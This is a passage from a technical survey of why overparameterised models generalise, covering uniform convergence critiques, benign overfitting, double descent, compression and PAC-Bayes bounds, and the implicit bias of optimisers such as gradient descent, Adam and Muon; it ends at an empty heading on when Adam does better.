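The noise in a new example is almost perpendicular to everything the classifier has stored, so the signal determines the classification, and the error rate on new examples is about 4 in 100,000. The noise in a training example matches the noise the classifier stored from it. Reversing the noise in the example makes it count against the correct label, and the classifier gets every reversed example wrong.

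Since the noise is symmetric, the reversed sample is as probable as the original. If one discards samples with a total probability of at most 1/4, then with probability at least 1/2 both the sample and its reversal remain. The class then contains a model that has almost no population risk but misclassifies every example in one of the remaining samples. One cannot discard the bad sample separately for each model, because every sample is bad for some model.

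Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a network trained to tell apart points from two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell as the training set grew. They then moved each training point to the nearest point on the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified every new point, even with 60,000 points, because its decision boundary bulged around each training point.

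The theorem applies only to bounds that limit the gap between empirical and population risk in both directions. In the linear example, the empirical risk on the bad sample is far above the population risk, which is harmless. A user worries about the population risk exceeding the empirical risk, and here it never does so by more than a tiny amount, because every returned model has a low population risk. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge this but argue that existing proof methods are all two-sided in effect. They also leave open whether uniform convergence might work for networks trained with explicit regularisation.

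### Uniform convergence for a nearby model

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied that uniform convergence can still do part of the job if one applies it to a different model. They pair the trained model $h$ with a surrogate $q$ that depends less on the details of the sample. The expected gap of $h$ then splits into three parts, each averaged over samples:

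$$L_D(h)-L_S(h)=\big[L_D(h)-L_D(q)\big]+\big[L_D(q)-L_S(q)\big]+\big[L_S(q)-L_S(h)\big].$$

Uniform convergence bounds only the middle part, the surrogate's own generalisation gap. Of the outer parts, one compares the two models on new data and the other compares them on the training data.

One example simplifies a construction by Nagarajan and Kolter. The inputs are strings of, say, 1,000 bits, and the label records whether at most half the bits are 1. A contrived learner returns a classifier that is right on every string except those made by flipping every bit of a training input. Its population risk is negligible, but it misclassifies every string in the flipped sample, which was as likely to be drawn as the training sample.

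The surrogate discards the first 30 bits of each training input and redraws them at random for every prediction. This leaves the expected risk unchanged. The surrogate misclassifies the opposite of a given training input only if the redrawn bits match, which has a probability of about one in a billion. Uniform convergence holds for these surrogates, and with 10,000 examples the resulting bound on the original classifier's expected gap is about 0.0005.

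This works because forgetting a few bits removes the dependence that caused the problem. Forgetting everything would make the argument circular, because the surrogate's risk would then be the quantity one wanted to bound. Negrea and colleagues also treat linear regression this way, but they do not construct a surrogate for a deep network. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, an obvious surrogate is the classifier with all its noise weights set to zero, which has a good bound. Nagarajan and Kolter had already considered it and argued that it does not fully explain why the original classifier does well. The two groups agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether an argument counts as an explanation by uniform convergence if it needs a second model and a separate reason why the two models have similar risk.

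### How a model can fit noise without harm

Interpolation means fitting every training example exactly, including noisy ones. In the papaya example, it can be done with almost no increase in population risk. The best threshold, 6, has a population risk of 0.20 and misclassifies three of the ten training papayas, those of softness 4.5, 5.5 and 9.4. A rule that keeps this threshold but reverses the prediction in an interval of width 0.001 around each of the three fits all ten. Only 3 papayas in 10,000 fall into these intervals, where the reversal raises the error rate from 0.2 to 0.8, so the population risk rises from 0.20 to 0.2002. A lookup table that predicts "bad" for all papayas outside the training set also fits all ten, but its risk is 0.44.

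The spiky rule still has a generalisation gap of 0.20, because its training error is zero and no rule can have a population risk below the noise level. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that this holds for every interpolating model, however much data there is. A valid bound on the gap therefore cannot show by itself that such a model is close to the best possible.

Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that large networks trained by stochastic gradient descent closely resemble the spiky rule, with a boundary that is simple overall but has many tiny fluctuations near the training points. However, whoever built the papaya rule already knew the best threshold, while a learner has to find such a model from the data alone.

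### Double descent

As a model gains parameters, its test error can fall, rise and then fall again, which is called double descent. The first fall and the rise are expected, because a larger model can represent more of the pattern in the data but then starts to fit noise. Test error peaks near the point where the model is just large enough to fit every training example, then falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew attention to double descent in 2019 and observed it in neural networks and in methods based on decision trees. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces it back at least to work by Manfred Opper and colleagues in 1989, and reproduces it in a deep image classifier and in a linear model.

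Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Suppose there are 100 examples and $p$ independent Gaussian features of equal variance, and the labels contain noise of variance 1. With fewer than 100 features, least squares has a single solution. With more, the learner takes the minimum-norm interpolator, the model with the smallest weights among those that fit every example. The noise adds $p/(99-p)$ to the expected squared error below the threshold and $100/(p-101)$ above it:

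| Features | 50 | 90 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error added by noise | 1.0 | 10 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

With exactly 100 features, only one model fits the data, and it needs very large weights to reproduce the noise. Each additional feature gives the learner more ways to fit the same noise, so it can use smaller weights.

Fitting the noise becomes harmless here, but most of the pattern is lost too. When all features have equal variance, the minimum-norm interpolator recovers on average only a fraction $100/p$ of the true weights, where $p$ is the number of features. With 10,000 features, it loses 99% of the pattern. To predict well, the interpolator needs features whose variances differ in a way that preserves the pattern while suppressing the noise.

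Some researchers dispute whether double descent contradicts the classical picture. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite work by Alicia Curth and colleagues, who found that for several of Belkin's methods the familiar U-shape returns if one measures complexity by an effective number of parameters. That work does not cover deep networks.

### Benign overfitting in linear regression

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows when the minimum-norm interpolator preserves the pattern in the data while the noise it fits has little effect on its predictions. This depends on how the variance of the inputs is distributed across directions, each a combination of features.

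In an invented case with 10,000 examples, the inputs have ten strong directions of variance 1, which carry the pattern, and a million weak directions of variance 0.00001. Each input's weak part has a squared length of about 10, and the weak parts of any two inputs are almost perpendicular. Adding $e/10$ times one training example's weak part to the model's weights corrects the prediction on that example by $e$ but changes the prediction on any other input by only about $e/1{,}000$.

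The model fits the noise in directions that hardly affect new predictions. On a new input, the 10,000 corrections have random signs and mostly cancel, so together they shift the prediction by about a tenth of the typical noise. This adds about 1% of the noise variance to the squared error.

The minimum-norm interpolator fits the pattern differently, using the strong directions because they add less to the squared norm. A weight of 1 on a strong direction adds 1 to the squared norm and affects all 10,000 examples. Producing the same effect example by example through the weak directions would add about 1,000. The interpolator uses the weak directions for what is left over.

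For the general statement, let $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ be the variances along the separate directions. Bartlett and colleagues define two effective ranks of the directions that remain after the first $k$:

$$r_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}},\qquad R_k=\frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}.$$

Both equal the number of remaining directions if these all have the same variance, and both are smaller if a few directions dominate. Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k$ is at least a constant multiple of $n$. It marks where the weak directions begin. If $k^*$ is small enough compared with $n$, the error that the noise adds is, up to constants,

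$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\Big),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The first term is the usual cost of estimating weights on $k^*$ strong directions. The second is small only if the weak directions far outnumber the examples. In the invented case $k^*=10$ and $R_{k^*}$ is a million, so the terms are 0.001 and 0.01. For the pattern to survive, $r_0$ must also be small compared with $n$, and here it is 20.

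Each of these conditions makes the other harder to meet, because the weak directions must be numerous but contain little variance in total. If the variance of each weak direction is raised to 0.1, reproducing the pattern through them adds only about 0.1 to the squared norm, a tenth of what using a strong direction would add. The model then recovers only about 9% of the true weights on the strong directions.

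Overfitting is also harmful if the variances fall too fast. If $\lambda_k=1/k^2$, then $r_k$ is roughly $k$, so $k^*$ is at least of the same order as $n$. There are too few weak directions with nearly equal variances, and the error from the noise stays above a constant multiple of $\sigma^2$ however much data the learner collects. For a fixed distribution in infinitely many dimensions, Bartlett and colleagues found that overfitting is benign only for a narrow range of decay rates. Among variances of the form $k^{-\alpha}(\ln(k+1))^{-\beta}$, it is benign only for $\alpha=1$ and $\beta>1$. They consider a large but finite number of dimensions, well above the number of examples, to be the more typical case.

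Later work returned to uniform convergence. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) applies it only to models that fit the sample exactly, and derives effective-rank conditions of this kind for other norms as well. Nagarajan and Kolter's reversed sample does not affect such a bound, because the model trained on the original sample does not fit the reversed one. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) gives conditions for a family of norms without requiring Gaussian data.

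It is unclear how much of this carries over to deep networks. Very wide networks can behave almost like linear models during training, but Bartlett and colleagues caution that even then their theorem does not apply directly, because it assumes inputs built from independent components. They also assume the minimum-norm solution, which gradient descent finds in linear regression when it starts from zero.

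### Bounds that depend on the trained model's description

The bound of 15 for a million weights treats all settings of the weights alike. The description-length bound, which earlier served to justify a form of Occam's razor, does not. It depends on how many bits it takes to write down the one model that training returned. Wilson gives a recipe for applying it to a network: train the network, measure its training error, compress it and measure the size of the file. If the file has $C$ bits, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

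$$L_D(h)\le L_S(h)+\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2+2\ln C+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The term $2\ln C$ accounts for marking where the file ends. The guarantee requires the compression method to be chosen in advance. It applies to the decompressed network, whose training error includes any errors introduced by compression.

This bound can tell true labels from random ones. A list of 50,000 random labels from ten classes contains about 166,000 bits of information, and a network that reproduces the list must need about as many, for all but a tiny fraction of such lists. Its file cannot be small. The table shows the penalty, the square-root term, for 50,000 examples and 95% confidence:

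| What the file must hold | Bits | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One million uncompressed 32-bit weights | 32,000,000 | 15 |
| A network that fits random labels, at least | 166,000 | 1.07 |
| A network that fits labels of which a random 20% are wrong, at least | 68,000 | 0.69 |
| A highly compressible network | 4,000 | 0.17 |

Such compressible networks exist. Wilson cites a 2022 proof by Sanae Lotfi and colleagues that, with at least 95% confidence, a network with millions of weights has an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. For the formula above to give the same bound, the network would have to fit in a file of about 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes, even if it made no training errors. Sharper inequalities for models with few training errors give that bound with files about three times as long.

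PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, can reduce the penalty further. The learner chooses a distribution $P$ over models before seeing the data and a distribution $Q$ afterwards. In one common form, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $Q$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}L_D(h)\le\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}L_S(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

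The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is small if $Q$ is spread over many models. Suppose $P$ gives equal weight to $2^{20}$ models, and $2^{15}$ of them fit the data. If $Q$ puts all its weight on one of the models that fit, the divergence is 20 bits, but if $Q$ is spread evenly over all of them, it is only 5 bits. The divergence can likewise be reduced for a network whose weights can change a little without affecting the training loss, because the later digits of its weights do not need to be specified. However, the guarantee covers the average risk of models drawn from $Q$, and one particular model could be worse.

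Both kinds of bound include the older theory as a special case. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) notes that a prior that gives every model equal weight yields the finite-class bound.

The third row of the table shows a weakness of description-length bounds. A model that fits wrong labels has to contain a record of them, and this record grows in proportion to the data, so the penalty is at least 0.69 for any number of examples. Yet the model's true error rate on equally noisy data could be close to 0.20, as the spiky papaya rule shows. The bounds therefore work well for networks that could have fitted noise but were trained on clean labels, while they cannot show that a model which did fit a lot of noise is nearly optimal.

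### Bounds for language models

Wilson reports that Lotfi, Marc Finzi and their colleagues have extended these bounds to language models, including ones with billions of weights, and kept them non-vacuous. The bounds apply to the expected next-token loss. The usual bounds need adapting because this loss has no upper limit and the tokens of a text are not independent.

A hypothetical model shows why non-vacuous bounds are possible at this scale. It has a billion weights of 4 bits each, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a trillion tokens of training text. Mixing its predictions with 10% of a uniform guess keeps the loss on any token below 19 bits and adds at most 0.15 bits to that loss. Uniform guessing has a loss of 15.6 bits, so a bound below that figure is non-vacuous.

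| What counts as one example | Number of examples | Penalty in bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| A token | 1 trillion | 0.7 |
| A document of 1,000 tokens | 1 billion | 22 |

If the training loss is 4 bits per token, the first row gives a bound of 4.7 bits per token. This bound requires no compression beyond rounding the weights to 4 bits, and even the finite-class bound gives the same figure. Models like this one are trained on far more tokens than they have weights, unlike the networks that Zhang and colleagues tested. Wilson observes that many language models are not overparameterised.

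The two rows bound different quantities. Documents may be close to independent draws, so the second row would bound the expected loss on a new document from the same source, but this bound is vacuous. Reducing the penalty to 1 bit would require compressing the billion weights into about a megabyte. A bound that counts tokens needs a different argument, which compares the loss at each position with its expected value given the preceding text. These differences average out even though the tokens are dependent. The resulting bound applies to the expected loss on a newly drawn next token after the contexts in the training text, and does not extend to contexts from new documents.

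### Whether a puzzle remains

Wilson argues that such bounds remove any mystery about why large networks generalise. In his view, they work because they combine a very flexible class with a preference for simple solutions. He compares them to a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that grows with the power of each term. The polynomial fits a simple curve smoothly, because the low powers are penalised least, but it can also fit pure noise. Explaining this behaviour requires no new theory of learning. Wilson adds that trained large networks often compress to smaller files than trained small ones, which would explain why extra weights help.

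Sterkenburg and colleagues accept the bounds but deny that they settle the question. The classical theorems link the simplicity of a class to a small gap between empirical and true risk, whatever the data are like. A description-length bound, however, is tight only if the models that fit the data have short descriptions in the chosen language. The theorem does not establish that such a model fits real photographs, because that depends on the photographs.

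Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a smaller norm did not mean a better model once the representation of the images had changed. They fitted MNIST exactly with a minimum-norm model and got a test error of 1.2%. After they transformed the images with a standard filter, the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390, but the error halved to 0.6%.

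Both sides have a point, because they are asking for different explanations. If a trained network's file is small, the bound proves that its population risk is low, assuming only that the data were drawn independently. To that extent Wilson is right that the old theory suffices. But the file size is measured after training, and the bound does not predict that it will be small. Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks tend more strongly towards compressible solutions.

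The data probably explain part of these networks' success. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss a proposal by Robert Batterman and James Woodward that deep networks succeed on images because natural images have particular statistical regularities that these networks are good at finding. They also cite experiments by Damien Teney and colleagues in which standard networks' bias towards simplicity suited image classification but not tabular data. If that is right, no single notion of simplicity will explain success in every domain. The rest of the explanation involves training, since a compressible model that fits the data is useful only if the optimiser finds it.

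## How the optimiser selects one solution among many

When many models fit the training data exactly, the optimiser determines which of them training returns. An optimiser's implicit bias is its tendency to reach some minimisers rather than others with the same training loss. For linear models, theorists can often identify the selected solution exactly, and it depends on how the optimiser measures the size of a step.

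### Three optimisers and one training example

A linear model with two weights predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. Its only training example has the input (1, 2) and the target 5, so every pair of weights with $w_1+2w_2=5$ fits exactly. The loss is the squared error, and its slope with respect to $w_2$ is always twice its slope with respect to $w_1$. Three optimisers start from zero and take small steps:

- Gradient descent moves the second weight twice as fast as the first, and the weights reach (1, 2).
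- Sign descent uses only the sign of each slope and moves every weight by the same amount. The weights reach (5/3, 5/3).
- Greedy coordinate descent changes only the weight with the steepest slope. The weights reach (0, 2.5).

All three models have a training loss of zero, but they disagree about the new input (1, 0):

| Optimiser | Weights | Prediction for (1, 0) | Euclidean norm | Largest weight | Sum of weights |
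|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | 1 | **2.24** | 2 | 3 |
| Sign descent | (1.67, 1.67) | 1.67 | 2.36 | **1.67** | 3.33 |
| Greedy coordinate descent | (0, 2.5) | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | **2.5** |

The last three columns are three norms, which measure the size of the weights. With negative weights, the last two use absolute values. The bold figures are the lowest values any exact fit can achieve. Each optimiser takes the step that lowers the loss fastest among all steps of a given size, but each measures size by a different norm. If size means the largest change to any weight, the best step changes both weights by the full amount allowed. If size means the sum of the changes, the best step changes only the weight with the steeper gradient. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) uses the same input to show that the smallest Euclidean norm and the smallest sum lead to different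 solutions.

### Why gradient descent finds the minimum-norm interpolator

The result for gradient descent holds for least squares with any number of examples. Each update is

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\frac{2\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\langle w_t,x_i\rangle-y_i\big)\,x_i,$$

which adds a combination of the training inputs to the weights. If the weights start at zero, they therefore always remain a combination of the training inputs. Suppose that they converge to an exact fit $\hat w$, and let $w$ be any other exact fit. Both make the same predictions on the training inputs, so $w-\hat w$ is perpendicular to every $x_i$. It is then also perpendicular to $\hat w$, and by Pythagoras's theorem

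$$\|w\|^2=\|\hat w\|^2+\|w-\hat w\|^2.$$

So $\hat w$ is the minimum-norm interpolator, whose predictions are good only under the conditions on the inputs described earlier for benign overfitting.

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) point out in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* that step size and batch size do not affect this limit, and that momentum does not either if the weights start at zero. The starting point does affect the limit, because gradient descent converges to the exact fit nearest to where it starts. In the example, starting at (2, −1) leads to (3, 1), which changes the prediction for (1, 0) from 1 to 3.

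The other two optimisers do not follow such a simple rule once there are several examples. Take the inputs (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, −2) with targets 3 and 1. The exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights is (3, 1, 0), with a sum of 4. Greedy coordinate descent starts with the third weight, which has the steepest slope. With very small steps, it raises this weight to 1/6, then changes only the other two. It ends at (8/3, 4/3, 1/6), with a sum of about 4.17. Gunasekar and colleagues give a counterexample in another norm, where the limit depends on the step size and differs from the minimum-norm solution even as the steps become infinitely small.

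Gradient descent can also reach a different solution if the same model is written differently. Zhao analyses linear models in which each weight is the square of a trainable number, $w_i=u_i^2$. In the two-weight example, with very small gradient steps on $u$, each weight grows in proportion to its current size, so the weight with the steeper slope outgrows the other. If both $u_i$ start at 0.01, the weights end near (0.02, 2.49), close to the solution of greedy coordinate descent. If both start at 1, the weights end near (1.35, 1.82). Deep networks also multiply trainable numbers together, one from each layer, so we cannot assume that gradient descent selects the solution with the smallest weights.

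### Classification, where the weights never stop growing

Suppose the labels $y_i$ are $+1$ or $-1$ and the training data are linearly separable, meaning that some linear classifier labels every example correctly. With two labels, cross-entropy becomes the logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-y\langle w,x\rangle})$. Doubling the weights of a correct classifier lowers its loss on every training example without changing any of its predictions. Repeated doubling brings the training loss as close to zero as one likes, but the loss never reaches zero, so it has no minimiser. During training the weights grow without limit, so the useful question is which direction they take.

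Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that for a small enough fixed step size and any starting point,

$$w_t=\hat w\ln t+\rho_t,$$

where $\hat w$ is the shortest vector with $y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle\ge1$ for every training example. For almost all data sets the remainder $\rho_t$ stays bounded, and it never grows faster than $\ln\ln t$. The direction of the weights therefore converges to that of $\hat w$. This is also the direction with the largest margin, since having the shortest weights for a given smallest score is the same as having the largest smallest score for a given length.

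The proof idea is easiest to see with the exponential loss $e^{-y\langle w,x\rangle}$, which is almost equal to the logistic loss when the score $y\langle w,x\rangle$ is large. Each example then contributes $e^{-y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle}\,y_ix_i$ to the update. If two examples have scores of 10 and 12, the first contributes with about 7 times the weight of the second. When the weights have doubled, the scores are 20 and 24 and the ratio is about 55. In the end only the examples with the lowest scores matter, and the direction becomes a combination of these examples alone:

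$$\hat w=\sum_i\alpha_i\,y_ix_i,\qquad \alpha_i\ge0,\qquad \alpha_i=0\ \text{ unless }\ y_i\langle\hat w,x_i\rangle=1.$$

No weights that satisfy the constraints are shorter than $\hat w$. If $y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle\ge1$ for all $i$, then $\langle w,\hat w\rangle\ge\sum_i\alpha_i=\|\hat w\|^2$, so $w$ is at least as long as $\hat w$.

The training loss falls as $1/t$, but the distance from the limiting direction falls only as $1/\ln t$. Going from a million steps to a trillion lowers the loss by a factor of a million but only halves that distance. Soudry and colleagues see this slow convergence as one reason why further training can improve a classifier that already makes no training errors. The loss on held-out examples can rise at the same time, because the loss on any example that stays misclassified grows with the weights.

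When inputs have more dimensions than there are examples, infinitely many directions can separate the data, and only some of them generalise. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains the success of gradient descent in such cases by combining Soudry and colleagues' theorem with generalisation bounds that depend on the margin. This explanation works only if the data can be separated with a large margin.

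### A different margin for each optimiser

Gunasekar and colleagues extended the result to optimisers that measure their steps in other norms. Each optimiser maximises the margin among weights of size 1 in its own norm. The same short argument proves this for all of them when the loss is exponential and the steps are very small.

Let $\gamma$ be the largest margin that weights of norm 1 can have, and let $u$ be weights that achieve it. A small step of size $s$ along $u$ raises every example's score by at least $\gamma s$, which lowers the total loss by at least a fraction $\gamma s$. The optimiser takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for its size, so it does at least as well. If the weights start at zero and the step sizes add up to $T$, the total loss on $n$ examples falls from $n$ to at most $ne^{-\gamma T}$. The lowest score $m$ satisfies $e^{-m}\le ne^{-\gamma T}$, and the norm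 of the weights is at most $T$. As soon as $m$ is positive,

$$\text{margin}=\frac{m}{\|w\|}\ge\gamma-\frac{\ln n}{T}.$$

As $T$ grows, the margin approaches $\gamma$, which no classifier can exceed.

The same reasoning fails for regression because the optimiser moves only a finite distance, so its early steps remain part of the final solution, as the third weight did in the three-weight example. In separable classification, the weights grow without limit, so the early steps make up a vanishing share of them.

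| Optimiser | Norm in which it maximises the margin |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Euclidean norm |
| Sign descent | Largest absolute weight |
| Greedy coordinate descent | Sum of absolute weights |
| Idealised Muon | Spectral norm: the most by which the weight matrix can stretch a vector of length 1 |

If the input (1, 2) now has the label $+1$, the first three optimisers reach the directions (1, 2), (1, 1) and (0, 1). Sign descent reaches (1, 1), which gives the new input (3, −2) a positive score, while the other two directions give it a negative score. Idealised Muon replaces a gradient matrix $U\Sigma V^\top$ with exactly $UV^\top$. Chen Fan, Mark Schmidt and Christos Thrampoulidis proved its spectral bias for linear classifiers in 2025.

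These results assume that every step uses the whole training set. Li, Tang and Zou (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient*, show that small batches can change the outcome for optimisers that rescale every step to a fixed size. Suppose the loss on three examples has slopes of −1, −1 and +5 with respect to one weight. The average slope is +1, so sign descent on all three lowers the weight. If it processes the examples one at a time, it raises the weight twice and lowers it once. Li and colleagues construct a data set on which a small-batch method of this kind fails to classify the training examples correctly. With momentum, which averages gradients over many steps, the margin comes close to its maximum, and closer still with larger batches or a longer average. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent does not have this problem, because its steps scale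 with the gradients. With small enough steps, it reaches the Euclidean maximum margin.

### What carries over to neural networks

The theory extends furthest for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all weights by a positive number $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$ for some fixed $L$. Networks with $L$ layers of ReLU units (which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise) have this property if the layers add no constants. As in the linear case, scaling up all the weights then lowers the loss without changing the predicted labels.

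Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li showed in 2019 that once gradient descent classifies all training examples of such a network correctly, any direction that its weights approach satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for maximising the Euclidean margin. The slopes must meet these conditions at an optimum. For a linear classifier, meeting them guarantees the largest margin, but a deep network can meet them with weights whose margin is not the largest, even among nearby weights. Nikolaos Tsilivis and colleagues later proved the analogous result for other norms.

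Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, added momentum and Adam. In their theorem, Adam's limiting direction satisfies the KKT conditions for the norm given by the largest absolute weight, the same as for sign descent. For Muon, the norm is the largest spectral norm of any layer. The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The learning rate falls faster than $t^{1/L-1}$, though slowly enough that the steps add up to an infinite total. For three layers, this means faster than $t^{-2/3}$.
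- The direction of the weights converges to one that has a positive margin.
- The network's output changes smoothly with its weights. Ordinary ReLU units violate this, but squared ones satisfy it.
- Muon computes $UV^\top$ exactly, and Adam omits the stability constant, a small number that implementations add to the denominator of its steps to avoid dividing by zero.

The proof also replaces discrete steps with continuous motion and uses the full training set throughout. Two papers from autumn 2026 show that the first and last listed assumptions matter a great deal.

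### Adam and the learning-rate schedule

Many training runs keep the learning rate constant or lower it only slowly. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, found in November that Adam then no longer behaves like sign descent. They assume a learning rate proportional to $t^\alpha$ and a network with homogeneity $L$:

| Schedule | For three layers | Margin that Adam maximises, in the KKT sense |
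|---|---|---|
| $\alpha<\frac1L-1$ | Falls faster than $t^{-0.67}$ | Largest absolute weight |
| $\frac1L-1\le\alpha\le\frac1L-\frac12$ | In between | Largest absolute weight, if the gradient settles into a direction with no zero entries |
| $\alpha>\frac1L-\frac12$ | Falls more slowly than $t^{-0.17}$, or stays constant | A weighted Euclidean margin that depends on the training run |

Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. When the learning rate falls rapidly, the gradient changes little over the period these averages cover, so they match the current gradient and its square. The division then leaves only the gradient's sign.

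With a constant rate and more than two layers, the gradients shrink so fast that large gradients from early in training dominate the average of squares. The denominators of different weights then shrink in proportion. If early gradients were ten times larger for one weight than for another, the first weight's denominator can stay about ten times larger permanently, even after the two gradients become equal. Adam then acts like gradient descent with momentum and a separate, fixed learning rate for each weight. The starting point helps set these rates by influencing the early gradients.

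Gronich and Vardi use this mechanism to show that, in this regime, Adam does not maximise any fixed margin in deep linear networks. The simplest case has two inputs and one unit per layer, so the network computes a linear function of its inputs. On a single data set of two examples, changing only the starting point can move the final direction anywhere within a chosen range. No fixed norm can explain this, because all of these directions would have to maximise the margin under that norm. For wider linear networks, the proof rules out every convex measure of the weights, including all squared norms.

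They tested the theory on three-layer ReLU networks trained to separate even from odd digits in 1,024 images. The margin relative to the largest absolute weight ended highest with a learning rate of $t^{-0.7}$, while with a constant rate it was small and falling. Adding the usual stability constant of $10^{-8}$ made little difference for most of the training. Late in training, the constant dominated the denominators in Adam's updates, which should eventually push Adam towards maximising the Euclidean margin, but the schedules still ranked in the same order when the runs ended.

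### Muon in practice

Standard implementations of Muon only approximate $UV^\top$. They divide the gradient $G$ by $\|G\|+\varepsilon$, where $\|G\|$ is the Euclidean norm of all its entries and $\varepsilon$ is usually $10^{-7}$. They then apply the polynomial

$$p(s)=3.4445\,s-4.7750\,s^3+2.0315\,s^5$$

five times to the singular values, the entries of $\Sigma$, which brings most of them close to 1. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, proved in October that on separable data this version of Muon eventually maximises the Euclidean margin, as gradient descent does, and not the spectral one. (For matrices, the Euclidean norm is also known as the Frobenius norm.)

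As training proceeds, the gradient becomes much smaller than $\varepsilon$, so the first operation approximately divides by the constant $\varepsilon$. For tiny $s$, the polynomial multiplies $s$ by about 3.4445, so five applications multiply it by about 485. The whole update is then approximately $485\,G/\varepsilon$, an ordinary gradient step. The deviations from exact gradient steps shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. The weights of the two methods therefore stay within a bounded distance of each other while growing without limit, so they converge to the same direction.

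Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a single example whose input is the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$. The solution that maximises the Euclidean margin has diagonal weights in the ratio 2 to 1, while the one that maximises the spectral margin has equal weights. Removing $\varepsilon$ alone does not restore the equal weights, because the five applications of the polynomial overshoot and the ratio stays between 0.56 and 0.75, which maximises neither margin. A different polynomial can recover the maximum spectral margin if the number of applications grows with the logarithm of the training time. In their theorem, this number reaches 69 after a million steps.

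For inputs of norm 1 and the default settings, the proof for the logistic loss requires a step size below $10^{-9}$, far smaller than those used in practice. In experiments on the one-example problem, the weights approached the 2-to-1 ratio even with a step size of 0.05 and $\varepsilon=0.001$. But the change happens only once the gradient is small compared with $\varepsilon$. Language-model pretraining stops at a loss well above zero, so the gradient may never become that small, and the limits derived for separable data may not describe the resulting model.

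### Whether the selected solution predicts better

A solution with a smaller norm or larger margin does not necessarily predict better. In the example with input (1, 2) and target 5, gradient descent finds a solution that is correct on every new input if the true weights are (1, 2), sign descent does so if the true weights are equal, and greedy coordinate descent does so if only the second input matters. The single training example is the same in all three cases, so it cannot be used to tell which solution is correct.

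Varma and Hassibi (2025), in *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression*, studied which exact fit predicts best when there are more weights than examples and the inputs are Gaussian. Among solutions that minimise a convex function of the weights, they found that the best function depends on the distribution of the true weights, the variances of the inputs and the amount of noise. The Euclidean norm is optimal in special cases, such as when the true weights are independent draws from a single normal distribution with mean zero and the labels contain no noise. The minimum-norm interpolator is then the probability-weighted average of all weight vectors consistent with the data, so no other estimate has a lower expected squared error.

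Kim, Song and Yun (2026), in *From Geometry to Generalization*, proved that row-normalised descent finds a linear classifier that predicts strictly better than those found by Adam and Muon on a particular kind of data. The classifier has one row of weights per class, computes a score from each row and predicts the class with the highest score. Row-normalised descent rescales the gradient so that every row moves by the same Euclidean distance at each step. Several recent optimisers for language models include this kind of rescaling.

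In their data model, each of $k$ classes has a mean drawn from a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in all $d$ dimensions. Training and test examples are class means plus Gaussian noise, again equal in all dimensions. The number of classes grows in proportion to $d$. For large enough $d$, with probability at least $1-e^{-\sqrt d}$ over the training data, row-normalised descent on the full training set ends with a higher population accuracy than sign descent, Adam or idealised Muon. The three kinds of optimiser maximise margins in different norms, which makes their rows point in different directions:

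| Optimiser | Direction of each class's weights | Average angle to the class mean |
|---|---|---|
| Row-normalised descent | The class mean | 0° |
| Sign descent and Adam | The signs of the class mean's coordinates | 37° |
| Idealised Muon | The class mean after all singular values of the matrix of centred means have been made equal | 21° if there are twice as many classes as dimensions |

When the noise is equal in every dimension, the best boundary between two classes is perpendicular to the line between their means. Row-normalised descent approaches this boundary, but sign descent does not, because it gives the same weight to every coordinate, however well that coordinate separates the classes. For a class mean of (2, 0.1), the second coordinate adds as much noise to the score as the first but only a twentieth of the signal.

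The error rates of all these methods fall to zero as $d$ grows. For row-normalised descent and Adam they fall roughly as

$$e^{-\frac{d}{4r^2}\cos^2\theta},$$

where $r$ is the standard deviation of the test noise in each dimension and $\theta$ is the angle in the table. The squared cosine is 1 for row-normalised descent and $2/\pi\approx0.64$ for Adam. If $d/r^2$ is 50, Adam's error rate is therefore higher by a factor of roughly 90.

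### When Adam does better

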